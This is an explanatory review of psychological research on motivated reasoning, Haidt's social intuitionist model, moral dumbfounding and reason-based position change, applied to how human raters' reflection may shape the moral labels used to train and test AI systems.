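# How reflection can strengthen motivated reasoning and political bias in moral judgments

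## Reflection, motivated reasoning and moral labels

Reflection is slow, deliberate thought about a judgment. Many psychologists who study judgment think it corrects mistakes in quick, intuitive answers. Other researchers argue that on moral and political questions it can do the reverse, because people who think harder may also find better arguments for the verdict they favoured from the start. The dispute now has practical consequences for artificial intelligence, where developers train and test systems on people's moral verdicts, and some projects now ask those people to think before they answer.

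### How moral labels come about

A moral label is a rater's recorded judgment on a moral question, which developers use to train or test an AI system. Raters, also called annotators, are typically people paid per task on platforms such as Prolific or Mechanical Turk, but a language model can also do the rating.

Some moral labels serve as the correct answers in tests of language models. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset for measuring how well a language model predicts widely shared moral judgments. It holds more than 130,000 scenarios, some as simple as a person feeding expired meat to a neighbour's dog, and it still appears in recent work such as *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026). For *MoCa* (2023), which compares human and model judgments of short stories, researchers paid Prolific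 workers $12 an hour, gathered 25 responses per story and used the answers in yes-or-no form.

Other labels are used to train AI systems. In an experiment in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023), people rated the morality of 50 actions, and their ratings served as the reward for a learning agent. The usual method for chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback, adds a reward model. Raters pick the better of two answers, the reward model learns to predict their picks, and the chatbot trains against the reward model's scores. When raters disagree, developers typically take a majority vote or an average, or let an expert decide, and keep a single "gold" label, according to *Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026).

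Raters often disagree. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020), in *Scruples*, collected 625,000 judgments on 32,000 real-life anecdotes and found that many of the situations divide people. Some of this disagreement is error, where a rater misread the text or ignored the guidelines. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) classes the rest as subjective, meaning that the correct label depends on the rater's own values, feelings, tastes or opinions. *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (2024), a project that codes moral content in social media posts, goes further, stating in its guidelines that nobody can objectively determine the true accuracy of a moral code. So a project that wants to remove bias from its labels usually has no set of correct answers to check them against.

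In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) give the usual argument for asking raters to reflect. They argue that people construct their preferences on unfamiliar questions rather than already having them, and that deliberate thought helps them do this well. In their system, a language model discusses examples of an AI agent's behaviour with the user, guesses which features drive the user's judgments, suggests features the user may have overlooked and asks for a response. A model then uses the whole conversation to judge new cases on the user's behalf. In two small studies with 30 participants in total, one of them on dilemmas for self-driving cars, the reflective version was 9 to 12% more accurate than a version without the dialogue.

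Accuracy here means agreement with the labels that the same participant gave after the dialogue. It would therefore rise if the participant had reached a fairer view by thinking it through, but also if they had only worked out a defence of a prejudice and then applied it consistently.

Arzberger and colleagues aimed instead to make raters' standpoints visible in the data. They asked 30 crowd workers to judge the fairness of short texts and, while doing so, to name the parts of their own background that shaped the judgment. The workers slowed down, considered other people's perspectives and sometimes changed their minds. Given the study's aim and qualitative design, we cannot tell from it whether the labels became less partisan.

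### Intuition, deliberation and the tests

Psychologists often call fast thinking System 1 and slow thinking System 2. Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, gives the example of recognising your maths teacher's face, which is immediate and effortless however clever or tired you are, whereas finding the square root of 19,163 requires knowing a procedure and making the effort to carry it out. On the standard account, System 2 overrides and corrects System 1, but Isler and Yilmaz (2022), in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, note that more recent theories describe a more complicated relationship.

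Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test is the best-known measure of how readily a person checks a first impulse. In the most famous of its three items, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and respondents must work out the price of the ball. The answer that first comes to mind is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, so the ball must cost five cents. People who answered correctly had often written down 10 cents first and crossed it out. Among 3,428 respondents, most of them students at American universities, the average score was 1.24 out of 3. A third scored zero and 17% answered all three correctly.

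Numeracy scales measure an ability related to cognitive reflection. In *Development and Testing of an Abbreviated Numeracy Scale*, Weller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2013) define numeracy as the ability to understand, manipulate and use numerical information, including probabilities. A typical item from the Berlin Numeracy Test, quoted in *Numerate people are less likely to be biased by regular science reporting*, asks how often a five-sided die would show an odd number in 50 throws (30, on average). According to *Understanding Health Risk Comprehension*, factor analyses place questions like the bat-and-ball problem on the same numerical ability factor as ordinary numeracy items. A high score on the Cognitive Reflection Test may therefore reflect a habit of checking answers, skill with arithmetic, or both.

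These tests measure cognitive sophistication, an umbrella term for a person's standing ability or disposition to reason well. It seems fairly stable. *The non-effects of repeated exposure to the Cognitive Reflection Test* (Meyer, Zhou and Frederick, 2018) followed 14,053 Mechanical Turk workers who took the test up to 25 times, and each further attempt added only 0.024 correct answers on average. That is reassuring for anyone who wants to screen raters with the test, although raters in 2018 could not yet get the answers from a chatbot.

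### Two goals in reasoning

Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by a wish to reach a particular conclusion, and people who reason well can still do it. The standard account comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) defines motivation broadly as "any wish, desire, or preference that concerns the outcome of a given reasoning task" and distinguishes two goals. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while someone with a directional goal wants a particular answer. Both goals work by influencing which memories, beliefs and rules of inference people use. People with an accuracy goal use those they consider most appropriate, and people with a directional goal use those most likely to produce the answer they want.

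Kunda did not think people can believe whatever they like. On her account they try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they accept the desired conclusion only if they manage it. They search memory for support, find some, and feel objective, unaware that they have looked at only a part of what they know and that a different wish would have sent them to a different part. Students who want to believe in their academic future, for instance, may recall more of their successes than their failures. This is why greater reasoning ability might make matters worse. If the limit on motivated belief is the quality of the case one can construct, a better reasoner has a looser limit. (The inference is tempting rather than proven, and a better reasoner may also be quicker to see that the case is weak.)

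Kunda's evidence on accuracy goals is mixed. People who expected to justify their judgments to others relied less on first impressions and used ethnic stereotypes less when marking essays, but only if they were told they would have to do so before they saw the information. Accuracy goals did not reduce some other biases. In one experiment that Kunda reviews, Lord, Lepper and Preston found that telling people to be objective and unbiased did not stop them from judging unwelcome research more harshly than welcome research. Asking them how they would have judged the same study if it had found the opposite removed the bias.

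Careful thought and partisanship can also occur together. Howard-Pitney, Borgida and Omoto gave students arguments for and against raising the drinking age to 21. Those who cared most about the issue thought more thoroughly about both sets of arguments, but they produced more thoughts supporting their own side and a higher share of hostile thoughts about the other. Kunda calls this study only suggestive, since the students who cared most already held more extreme views. She also thought the evidence was limited for the mechanism she proposed, a biased search of memory.

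Three related terms are easy to confuse with motivated reasoning. Rationalization means producing reasons after reaching a verdict, to justify it. In Jonathan Haidt's social intuitionist model, this is how moral argument normally works. Identity-protective cognition is motivated reasoning that aims to keep one's beliefs in line with those of one's group. *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States* says that, under this theory, ideology and cognitive sophistication interact, so that the strongest reasoners are the most polarized. Motivated numeracy applies the idea to arithmetic. Dan Kahan and colleagues argued from an experiment with figures on gun control that people who are good with numbers use the skill selectively, when it yields a politically welcome answer.

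### Being reflective, being told to reflect, being trained

"Reflection" can mean several things, which a labelling project would have to arrange separately. The project can recruit reflective people, which means selecting for cognitive sophistication. It can induce reflection in participants, whatever their sophistication, through an instruction, extra time or a writing task. Or it can teach people to reason better, perhaps by showing them common errors and explaining the right answers.

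Evidence about one of these does not carry over to the others. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023) point out in *Reasoning about climate change* that people who score high on the tests differ from low scorers not only in how long they think but also in their knowledge, prior beliefs and even intuitions. If high-scoring partisans disagree more, that does not show that ten more seconds of thought would push an average partisan in the same direction.

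Telling people to reflect also does not reliably make them do so. Isler and Yilmaz randomly assigned 3,667 people to 18 conditions and gave them reasoning problems with known answers. Telling people to rely on reason rather than emotion did not improve their performance, and neither did making them wait 10 or 20 seconds before answering. Asking them to justify each answer in writing helped, as did paying them for correct answers and giving them a short training exercise on common biases. A null result from a "please think carefully" prompt is therefore weak evidence about the effects of reflection, since the prompt may have changed very little. The problems were not political, so the experiment shows which methods get people to think but not how thinking affects their judgments on divisive moral questions.

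### The factual and the value part of a verdict

Suppose a rater reads that a hospital has dismissed a nurse for refusing a vaccine, and must mark the dismissal "wrong" or "not wrong". The judgment rests partly on whether the rule reduces patient deaths, and by how much, which evidence can in principle settle. It also rests on whether it is fair to make a person's livelihood depend on a medical decision about their own body. Facts can make this question of value more or less pressing, but they can't settle it.

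A single moral label reflects both a rater's factual beliefs and their moral views. Two raters may label a vaccine rule differently because they disagree about its fairness, even if they agree that it saves lives. They may also share the same views on fairness but give different labels because one of them thinks the vaccine does little to stop transmission. It is impossible to tell from the labels alone which kind of disagreement caused the difference.

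Motivated reasoning can enter at either the factual or the value part of a judgment. A rater who dislikes mandates for political reasons may scrutinise the evidence of benefit more sharply, and a supporter may accept it without much checking. Either may also choose principles selectively, invoking bodily autonomy on one item and dropping it on the next, where it would help the other side. Motivated reasoning about facts is much easier to detect, because factual claims can be checked. For the value part, a researcher can look for inconsistency across matched cases, or for a change under reflection, but cannot mark the answer itself as mistaken.

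### How researchers measure amplification

A conclusion is concordant if it agrees with a person's political side and discordant if it conflicts with it. The partisan gap is the difference between two political sides in how often they give a certain answer or verdict. Amplification occurs when the partisan gap grows with more reflection or cognitive sophistication.

For questions with a right answer, researchers score each response as correct or incorrect and fit a regression. In its simplest form:

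log-odds of a correct answer = b0 + b1·C + b2·S + b3·(C × S)

C is 1 when the correct answer is concordant for that person and 0 when it is discordant. S is the person's cognitive sophistication, scaled so that 0 is average. The coefficient b1 is the advantage of concordance for an average reasoner, b2 is the benefit of sophistication when the correct answer is discordant, and b3 is the coefficient on the product of C and S. At any level of S, the advantage of concordance is b1 + b3·S. If b3 is positive, the advantage grows with sophistication, which is amplification. If b3 is zero, the advantage stays the same, and if b3 is negative, it shrinks.

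As an invented example, let b0 = 0, b1 = 0.4, b2 = 0.5 and b3 = 0.3. A person one unit below average in sophistication gets 38% of discordant and 40% of concordant items right, a gap of two percentage points. A person one unit above average gets 62% and 77%, a gap of 15 points. The more sophisticated person is more partisan by this measure but also more accurate on both kinds of item. Sophistication can therefore amplify partisan bias without making people less accurate, which popular accounts of this research tend to leave out.

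The choice of scale also matters. A constant advantage of 0.4 in log-odds amounts to about ten percentage points when the baseline is 50% correct, but only three when it is 90%. Two analysts can therefore disagree about the same data if one looks at percentages and the other at the product term, particularly when the questions are very easy or very hard.

Prior beliefs, meaning what a person held to be true before seeing the evidence, pose a harder problem. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021), in *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, object that political identity and prior factual beliefs are often correlated in these experiments. Someone who rejects a discordant claim may be protecting their party, or may find the claim implausible given what they already believe. The second response can be rational, because a report that contradicts much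 of what you believe may well be unreliable. Researchers can address this problem by measuring prior beliefs separately and adding them, with their own product term, to the regression. This is feasible because party and belief are not perfectly correlated. For example, Bago and colleagues cite a survey in which 53% of conservative Republicans accepted that human activity contributes at least somewhat to global warming.

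When moral verdicts can't be scored as right or wrong, researchers can measure how reflection changes the partisan gap. They randomly assign people to answer quickly or reflectively, then subtract the gap in the quick condition from the gap in the reflective one. Suppose that under time pressure 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans call the nurse's dismissal acceptable, a gap of 20 points. If the reflective figures are 55% and 45%, the gap has narrowed to 10. If reflection lowers both figures by five points, the gap stays at 20. If the figures are 68% and 36%, the gap has widened to 32, which counts as amplification. Because assignment is random, researchers can attribute the change to the condition, which they can't do with a correlation between verdicts and test scores.

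In a study of how people rate arguments about climate change, Bago and colleagues had one group memorise a pattern of dots and answer within 28 seconds, while the other group answered freely. This compares restricted thought with ordinary thought, so the difference they measured may not match the effect of adding a reflection step to a labelling project, which asks people to think more than they ordinarily would.

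Even a clear widening of the partisan gap after reflection has more than one possible explanation. Hurried people make careless choices, which pull both sides towards the middle. If a fifth of quick answers are random, a true gap of 30 points will show up as 24, and reflection that only removes the random answers will appear to polarize. Reflection may also help people work out what they value, and those values may differ by party. A narrower gap doesn't show that judgments have become fairer either, since both sides can converge on a shared mistake. Researchers can check which of these happened for the factual part of a judgment, but for the part that depends on values, the change in the gap is often the only measurement available.

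## Haidt's social intuitionist model and moral dumbfounding

Asking a rater to reflect can change a moral label only if reasoning has some influence on the verdict. Lawrence Kohlberg, who shaped much of moral psychology from the 1960s on, thought it does. He gave people dilemmas, such as whether a man named Heinz should steal a drug that may save his dying wife, and studied how they reasoned their way to an answer. On his account, people may take feelings into consideration, but they decide by reasoning. Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, argued that the verdict usually comes first, as a quick feeling of approval or disapproval, and that people then reason to justify it.

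### Six links between intuition, reasoning and other people

In his social intuitionist model, Haidt defines a moral intuition as a judgment of someone's action or character that appears suddenly in consciousness, with a good or bad feeling attached and no awareness of having weighed anything. He counts both intuition and reasoning as forms of cognition, so he is not simply contrasting emotion with thought.

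The model has six links. Suppose a friend tells you that a man called Robert has treated her badly. You disapprove of him at once, which is the intuitive judgment link. If someone asks why, you look for arguments that support the judgment you have already made. Haidt calls this the post hoc reasoning link, and it is what people ordinarily call rationalization. You may pass your arguments on to other people, which is the reasoned persuasion link. Haidt thinks such arguments work by giving the listener a new intuition, as Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech did through images more than logic. In the social persuasion link, a friend's condemnation of Robert inclines you to condemn him too, even without arguments.

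The remaining two links describe private thought, and Haidt considers both rare. In the reasoned judgment link, a person reasons their way to a verdict that contradicts their intuition. He expects this mainly when the intuition is weak and the person has mental capacity to spare, and he suspects that only philosophers do it often. If the intuition is strong, the person may state the reasoned verdict while still feeling the original intuition.

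In the private reflection link, thinking about a situation brings up a second intuition that conflicts with the first, often because the person has imagined being someone else in the situation. Abortion may feel wrong to someone who is thinking about the fetus, and right when their attention shifts to the woman. Haidt suggests that people then go back and forth, building a case for each side, until one side feels right.

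Haidt accepts that reasoning can change moral judgments, mostly when people reason with each other. He claims that people rarely change their judgments by reasoning on their own. This claim describes how people make moral judgments, not how they should. He accepts that following intuitions often leads to bad results in public policy and public health.

### Four arguments against reasoning as the usual cause

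Haidt's case against the older view begins with evidence that people evaluate things quickly. They register whether a word or a face is pleasant within a quarter of a second, and those who watch five seconds of a stranger's behaviour form almost the same impression as those who watch for much longer. Haidt argues that if quick evaluation is this common elsewhere, it probably produces most moral judgments too.

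Haidt next argues that reasoning tends to serve conclusions people already favour. Besides Kunda's review, he cites an experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, who showed research on both sides of the death penalty debate to students with strong opinions about it. The students accepted the supporting evidence uncritically and scrutinised the opposing evidence. Haidt adds that it would be strange if moral judgment had evolved purely for accuracy, since people who sometimes sided with their enemies against their friends would suffer badly for it. He compares someone defending a moral verdict to a lawyer building a case for a client, although they believe themselves to be a judge looking for the truth.

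People are also bad at identifying what caused their own judgments. Nisbett and Schachter gave some participants a placebo pill, told them it would cause the same symptoms as an electric shock, and then shocked them. These participants tolerated four times as much shock as those without the pill, apparently because they blamed the pill for their racing hearts. Only a quarter of them said they had made this connection. The rest invented other explanations, and one cited having built radios as a teenager. Haidt thinks people explain their moral verdicts in the same way, by picking a plausible reason from those their culture supplies.

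The last argument is that skill at moral reasoning has only a weak and inconsistent relationship with good behaviour once researchers take intelligence into account. Psychopaths can be intelligent and know the rules well, but they do not care about the people they hurt.

These arguments are not equally relevant to moral labels. The evidence about conduct concerns what moves people to act, whereas a rater only has to judge. Much of the evidence about speed and self-explanation comes from outside the moral domain, which is why Haidt presented the model as a plausible alternative and not as an established fact. The argument from motivated reasoning matters most for political items, such as abortion. Turiel, Hildebrandt and Wainryb found that people who believed that life begins at conception generally opposed abortion, while people who believed that it begins later generally did not. They took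 the belief to be the basis of the verdict. Haidt replies that the correlation fits the opposite explanation just as well, in which a gut feeling against abortion leads people to adopt the belief that justifies it. If so, an apparent disagreement about the facts may be a result of the verdicts people had already reached.

### The dumbfounding interviews

The best-known evidence for the model comes from interviews that Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) reported in *Moral dumbfounding*. Later authors usually cite the study as an unpublished manuscript, though Lund University's psychology department issued it as a report. It never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. The final sample was 30 people, according to Cillian McHugh's doctoral thesis, *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018).

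Participants discussed Heinz's dilemma, where the researchers expected ordinary reasoning, and two taboo stories written so that nobody came to harm. In the better-known story, a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, are travelling in France and decide to sleep together. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, decide not to do it again, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. In the other, a woman cooks and eats a piece of human flesh. In two non-moral tasks, the interviewer asked participants to drink juice into which he had dipped a sterilised cockroach, and to sign a piece of paper selling their soul for two dollars.

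After each answer, the interviewer asked for reasons and argued against them. Most people condemned Julie and Mark immediately and then searched for a justification. They mentioned inbreeding, then remembered the contraception. They predicted emotional damage, although the story ruled it out. Many finished with something like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong." The researchers called this state moral dumbfounding and defined it as "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a judgment without supporting reasons".

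Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019) report the figures for the incest story in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*. Before the discussion, 20% of participants said that the siblings' behaviour was OK, and afterwards 32% did. The original study became famous because about two thirds of the sample still condemned the behaviour after failing to defend their view. Less attention has gone to the three or four people out of 30 who changed their verdict during one conversation with a stranger, on a subject that most people find revolting.

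The rate of dumbfounding also depends heavily on the story. In later interviews about sexual morality, Haidt and Hersh found it in 7% to 60% of participants, depending on the scenario and the participants' political orientation. Among both liberals and conservatives, emotional reactions predicted condemnation well, while beliefs about harm did not.

### Did the participants have reasons after all?

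Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, asked what it would take to show that someone's verdict has no reasons behind it. They imagine a shopper, Cassie, who refuses a can of tuna solely because she doubts that it is dolphin-free. Bernie, whom she trusts completely, has no such doubts. If Cassie comes to share every factual belief he holds and still refuses because "it just doesn't feel right", her verdict no longer depends on her reasons. Participants who condemn Julie and Mark meet this standard only if they actually believe that nobody was harmed.

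When Royzman and colleagues used the original incest story, most participants refused to accept that sleeping together had done no damage to the siblings' relationship. These same participants showed the classic signs of dumbfounding, including confusion and admitting that they had no reasons. The researchers then counted cases using a strict definition of dumbfounding. Of 53 participants, 14 neither expected harm nor thought incest wrong as a matter of principle. Three of those 14 condemned the siblings, and one of the three (1.9% of the sample) held on to the verdict in the stubborn and puzzled way that the definition requires.

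*Searching for Moral Dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017) measured how often people stick to a moral judgment they can't give reasons for. In the first study, an interviewer challenged participants' reasons for their judgments of four stories. Participants admitted to having no reasons in 17% of cases, and in 9% they only made declarations such as "it's just wrong". Later studies used a computer task that presented written counterarguments and let participants select a statement admitting they had no reason. In a college sample 20% selected it, as did 16% of a Mechanical Turk sample. Across the studies, rates of dumbfounding ranged from 0% for Heinz's dilemma to 59% for the incest story.

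The gap between 1.9% and these figures comes largely from a disagreement about what counts as having a reason. Royzman and colleagues credited participants with a reason if they endorsed it when asked. McHugh and colleagues later objected that endorsing a reason does not show that the verdict was based on it. When they excluded only participants who had both stated a reason unprompted and endorsed it, dumbfounding reappeared. Ticking a reason on a list can itself be rationalization, so the method of Royzman and colleagues probably credits people with too many reasons. The stricter criterion, however, misses reasons that people have but cannot put into words.

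Stanley and colleagues suggested that people may condemn Julie and Mark for risking harm, even if they accept that none occurred. The interviewer's objections don't rebut this reason. We similarly condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely, because he could have killed someone. The researchers tested this explanation in four online experiments, making Julie and Mark first cousins so that verdicts would vary more.

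In the first experiment, 238 people rated how likely it was that the behaviour could have had harmful consequences and how wrong it was. The ratings correlated at 0.64 for the cousins and 0.42 for the cannibalism story. Two further experiments, with 205 and 200 people, added ratings of disgust and other emotions, and the third experiment used four new stories. Perceived risk again predicted condemnation, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.63. Disgust correlated with condemnation more strongly than perceived risk did in five of the six cases, reaching 0.80 for the cousins. These correlations don't show whether perceived risk or condemnation comes first, since people who already condemn an act may convince themselves that it is dangerous.

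The last experiment therefore varied whether participants were prompted to think about harm. Of 636 participants, some read about three ways the behaviour could have caused harm, and others read about three neutral ways events could have gone differently. On a seven-point scale, those who read about harm rated both the cousins' behaviour (5.04 against 4.57) and cannibalism (6.46 against 6.11) as more wrong. The effects are small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. They show that people respond to a reason when someone supplies it, but not whether participants in earlier studies had that reason in mind. The experiment is also relevant to reflection, because the average participant already leaned towards condemnation and a few minutes of reading reasons on that side made the verdict harsher.

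### Objections from Pizarro and Bloom, Fine and May

David Pizarro and Paul Bloom published a comment on Haidt's paper in 2003. They accepted that many verdicts are quick, but argued that earlier thought has shaped them. For example, people can deliberately take another person's point of view, and can choose the situations and company that will influence how they feel later. Pizarro and Bloom also pointed to evidence that people reason about moral dilemmas in their own lives. Haidt agreed that people do both, but disputed how often. He thought that people seldom reshape their intuitions by thinking on their own, and that other people do most of the reshaping.

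Fine (2006), in *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?*, made a similar case from experiments on stereotypes, which Haidt had used as an example of automatic judgment. In one, by Pendry and Macrae, people listened to an elderly woman called Hilda describe herself and then evaluated her. Those who expected to work with Hilda for a cash prize gave less stereotyped evaluations. They were also slower to switch off a light bulb that kept coming on while they listened, which suggests they were giving her more attention. So people who are motivated to be accurate and have attention to spare can keep a first reaction from determining their judgment.

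Fine also describes how a reasoned standard may become automatic. Monteith and Voils asked people low in prejudice to rate jokes, some of them racist. Participants who admitted that their reactions to minorities fell short of their own standards rated the racist jokes more favourably when a second task distracted them. Participants who reported no such conflict disliked the racist jokes whether or not they were distracted. Fine suggests that this second group no longer needed effort to respond as they thought they should.

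Haidt's model can accommodate these results through its reasoned judgment link, but he expected such cases to be rare and to leave the original intuition intact. Fine doubts both points, noting that over 90% of people report that they would respond to stereotyped groups at least somewhat differently from how they should. She agrees that nobody has established how often people act on this discrepancy.

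In one study she cites, Pressly and Devine found that participants corrected for stereotypes about African Americans, which they considered unacceptable, but freely applied stereotypes about skinheads, which they considered acceptable. This suggests that people override their reactions only when they disapprove of them. A partisan who thinks their reaction to a gun law or an abortion case is correct has no motive to override it.

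In *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018), the philosopher Joshua May argues that someone who cannot produce a reason on the spot, in an awkward interview about incest, may still have one. This is a good objection to the strong reading of dumbfounding, on which people have no reasons at all. Haidt's model can accommodate it, however, because he describes intuitions as the output of a largely unconscious set of moral concepts, and an unspoken sensitivity to risk could be one such intuition. Haidt may use "intuition" for what May calls a reason. For a project that asks raters to reflect, the term matters less than whether raters can consciously identify the consideration and revise it.

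May also doubts that feelings influence moral judgment as much as Haidt supposes. Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised participants to feel a pang of disgust at a particular word, and the participants then judged stories containing that word more harshly. But Landy and Goodwin's 2015 meta-analysis of such experiments found that incidental disgust has a very small effect on moral judgments, which may disappear after correcting for publication bias.

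Differences between people also fit poorly with the idea that reasoning only serves a person's first reaction. According to *Are good reasoners more incest-friendly?* (2014), Americans with higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test tended to reserve moral condemnation for acts that harm others, such as theft, whereas low scorers extended it to acts such as consensual sex between adult siblings. Even so, telling the low scorers to reflect might not have changed their minds.

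### Reasoning as a tool for argument

If reasoning so often defends what the reasoner already thinks, it is puzzling that people have the ability at all. In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that reasoning evolved for communication. People use it to find arguments that will convince others and to evaluate others' arguments.

Speakers and listeners benefit from different habits. Speakers who want to convince someone gain little from looking for arguments against themselves, so we should expect them to look mainly for arguments in their own favour. They can also be lazy, because offering the first argument that comes to mind and improving it if the listener objects takes less effort than anticipating every objection. Listeners risk being misled if they accept bad arguments and missing useful information if they reject good ones, so they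 do best to be demanding but open to persuasion.

On this view, a bias towards one's own side does little harm in a discussion between people who disagree. Each person saves effort by gathering the case for only one side, and the others find its weak points. But when someone reasons alone, nobody objects to the weak arguments, so they accumulate. The reasoner ends up with several reasons for the original opinion and none against it, and may well become more confident or more extreme.

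Evidence for the theory comes partly from studies of groups. In the Wason selection task, people have to choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. About one person in ten solves the abstract version when working alone. When Moshman and Geil had small groups of students discuss the problem, about three quarters of the groups solved it.

*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, published in 2016 by Trouche, Johansson, Hall and Mercier, is a more direct test. Participants solved reasoning problems and gave an argument for each answer. The researchers later showed them one of their own arguments as if it came from someone else. Among those who did not notice the trick, more than half rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject it if it had supported a wrong answer. This suggests that people evaluate their own reasoning better when they think it is someone else's.

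These experiments used logic problems with correct answers, in which nobody had a political stake. When people do have a stake, they may judge other people's arguments badly too. The students in the death penalty experiment, for example, were harsh on other people's research when they disliked its conclusions. Mercier and Sperber can explain this by saying that an unwelcome conclusion prompts listeners to produce counterarguments, and that producing arguments is the biased part. The explanation is consistent, but it implies that people evaluate arguments best when they have no preference about the answer. Discussion also needs disagreement to work, because members of a group that agrees from the start will give each other more arguments for the view they already share.

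Haidt gave similar practical advice in 2001. He recommended talking to people respected for their wisdom and open-mindedness, so that each person triggers conflicting intuitions in the other. He thought this helps because arguments change people's minds by making them feel differently about the case, while Mercier and Sperber think that people also respond to how good the argument is.

### What follows for a person told to reflect alone

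Haidt's model does not deal specifically with instructions to think harder, but it has implications for them. If a rater has a strong reaction to a story about abortion, telling them to reflect should produce a longer justification and the same label. Haidt proposed testing the reverse case. If researchers interfere with people's reasoning during a moral interview, the justifications should get worse while the verdicts stay the same. The model also implies that reflection would leave the gap between two political camps with firm intuitions about the same, because rationalization alone would not change their judgments, although people often cite Haidt to support the claim that reflection polarizes.

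The gap widens only if the reasons people find affect their verdicts. In Mercier and Sperber's account they do, because a lone reasoner who collects arguments for one side grows more sure of it. How much of this shows up in the data depends on the form of the label. A more confident rater can move from 5 to 6 on a seven-point scale, but a yes-or-no label changes only if the rater was already close to the line between yes and no.

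Raters with weak or divided intuitions are the most likely to change their labels. Haidt expects them to shift if they imagine the situation from another person's position. This suggests that the wording of the instruction matters, since "think carefully" does not ask them to imagine this. Mercier and Sperber expect people without a firm opinion to drift towards whichever answer is easiest to justify. That answer could favour one party, or it could equally follow an obvious rule. Neither theory predicts how large these shifts will be, or whether they are larger in people with more cognitive sophistication. Researchers can observe some of these shifts directly in experiments where people weigh reasons for and against their own moral decisions.

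Haidt also wrote that private moral reasoning may work objectively when a person has enough time and mental capacity, wants to be accurate, has no prior verdict to defend, and has no social relationship or cherished worldview at stake. Paid raters judging fictional strangers may meet most of these conditions when the story is about an unpaid debt. When it is about abortion or euthanasia, many raters will already have a verdict to defend, and giving them more time does not remove it.

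## Weighing reasons for and against a moral decision

Haidt's model predicts that people who reflect alone will mostly keep their first verdict. Researchers can test this by asking people to decide, showing them reasons, and asking them to decide again. Most people in these experiments keep their first answer. It is harder to tell whether they are defending it or simply still believe it, and whether the exercise drives opposing sides further apart.

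In *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) had participants choose between two options in moral dilemmas. Participants then read reasons for their choice, for the option they had rejected, or for both, and chose again. Those who read only opposing reasons switched more often than those who read only supporting reasons, but the effect was consistently small. Whichever reasons they read, participants were more likely to keep their first choice than to change it. The first choice accounted for most of the variance in the final choice, and the reasons accounted for relatively little.

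Participants also gave higher ratings to the reasons for their own choice, regardless of how they said they had made it. Ahmadi (2019), in *Ineffectiveness of Rational Reasons in Changing Moral Decisions*, used the same design in Iran and also found that few people switched and that participants preferred the reasons on their own side.

### The same test on political issues

Stanley, Henne and colleagues (2019), in *Resistance to Position Change, Motivated Reasoning, and Polarization*, applied the test to political issues. Earlier research of this sort had used issues such as gun control, on which many people have firm opinions and have already heard the arguments, so the researchers chose five less heated ones: fracking, animal testing, drone strikes overseas, the gold standard and standardised testing in schools.

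Each of 3,001 Mechanical Turk workers read a neutral paragraph about one issue and chose to support or oppose a policy. They rated their confidence that this position was the better one, from 1 to 9, and said whether they had based their choice on a feeling, at least one reason, or something else. They then read eight reasons for their side, eight against it, or all sixteen, taken from interest groups and popular websites. They rated how compelling each reason was and said whether they had considered it before. They then chose a position and rated their confidence again.

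Of the 1,000 people who read both sides, 85 changed their position. Among those who read only one side, 983 kept their position after reading supporting reasons, 810 kept it after reading opposing reasons, and the other 208 changed it. If the supporting and opposing groups were about equal in size, roughly 2% switched after reading supporting reasons and 19% after reading opposing ones.

Nearly one person in five gave up a political position after reading eight short arguments against it, which is more than the 2018 paper's title suggests. Stanley and colleagues nonetheless describe the effects as small for every issue except the gold standard, because knowing which reasons a person read does little to predict whether that person will switch. Knowing the reasons reduced prediction error by 2% for animal testing and 14% for the gold standard. Opposing reasons can multiply the chance of a switch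 and still do little to improve predictions, because most people keep their position and "no change" is a good guess for anyone.

People also had the least basis for their views on the gold standard. Among those who read both sides and kept their position, 42% had first decided without any reason, compared with at most 27% on the other four issues. Support for the gold standard fell from 51.5% to 44.6% after people read both sides. This fits Haidt's expectation that reasoning can have more influence when intuition is weak.

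How strongly people hold their views may matter more than which party they favour. ISSEP's *Facts Won't Save Us* describes 2025 research by Kossowska and colleagues in which people with more extreme views, on the left or the right, resisted counterevidence more than moderates did.

### Why people preferred the reasons on their own side

The researchers measured bias among the 915 people who read both sides and kept their position by subtracting each person's average rating of the reasons to oppose the policy from their average rating of the reasons to support it. This score was 3.58 points higher for supporters than for opponents. If both groups were equally biased, each rated its own reasons about 1.8 points above the other side's on a nine-point scale. The gap between the groups was largest for standardised testing (4.58) and smallest for the gold standard (2.91). Among the 85 people who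 switched, ratings did not differ significantly by first choice.

That contrast between people who stayed and people who switched is weaker evidence than it looks. People who find the other side's reasons better tend to switch, so almost by definition, those who stay preferred their own side's reasons. They may have stayed because of how they rated the reasons, but a settled view could equally have produced both the ratings and the decision to stay.

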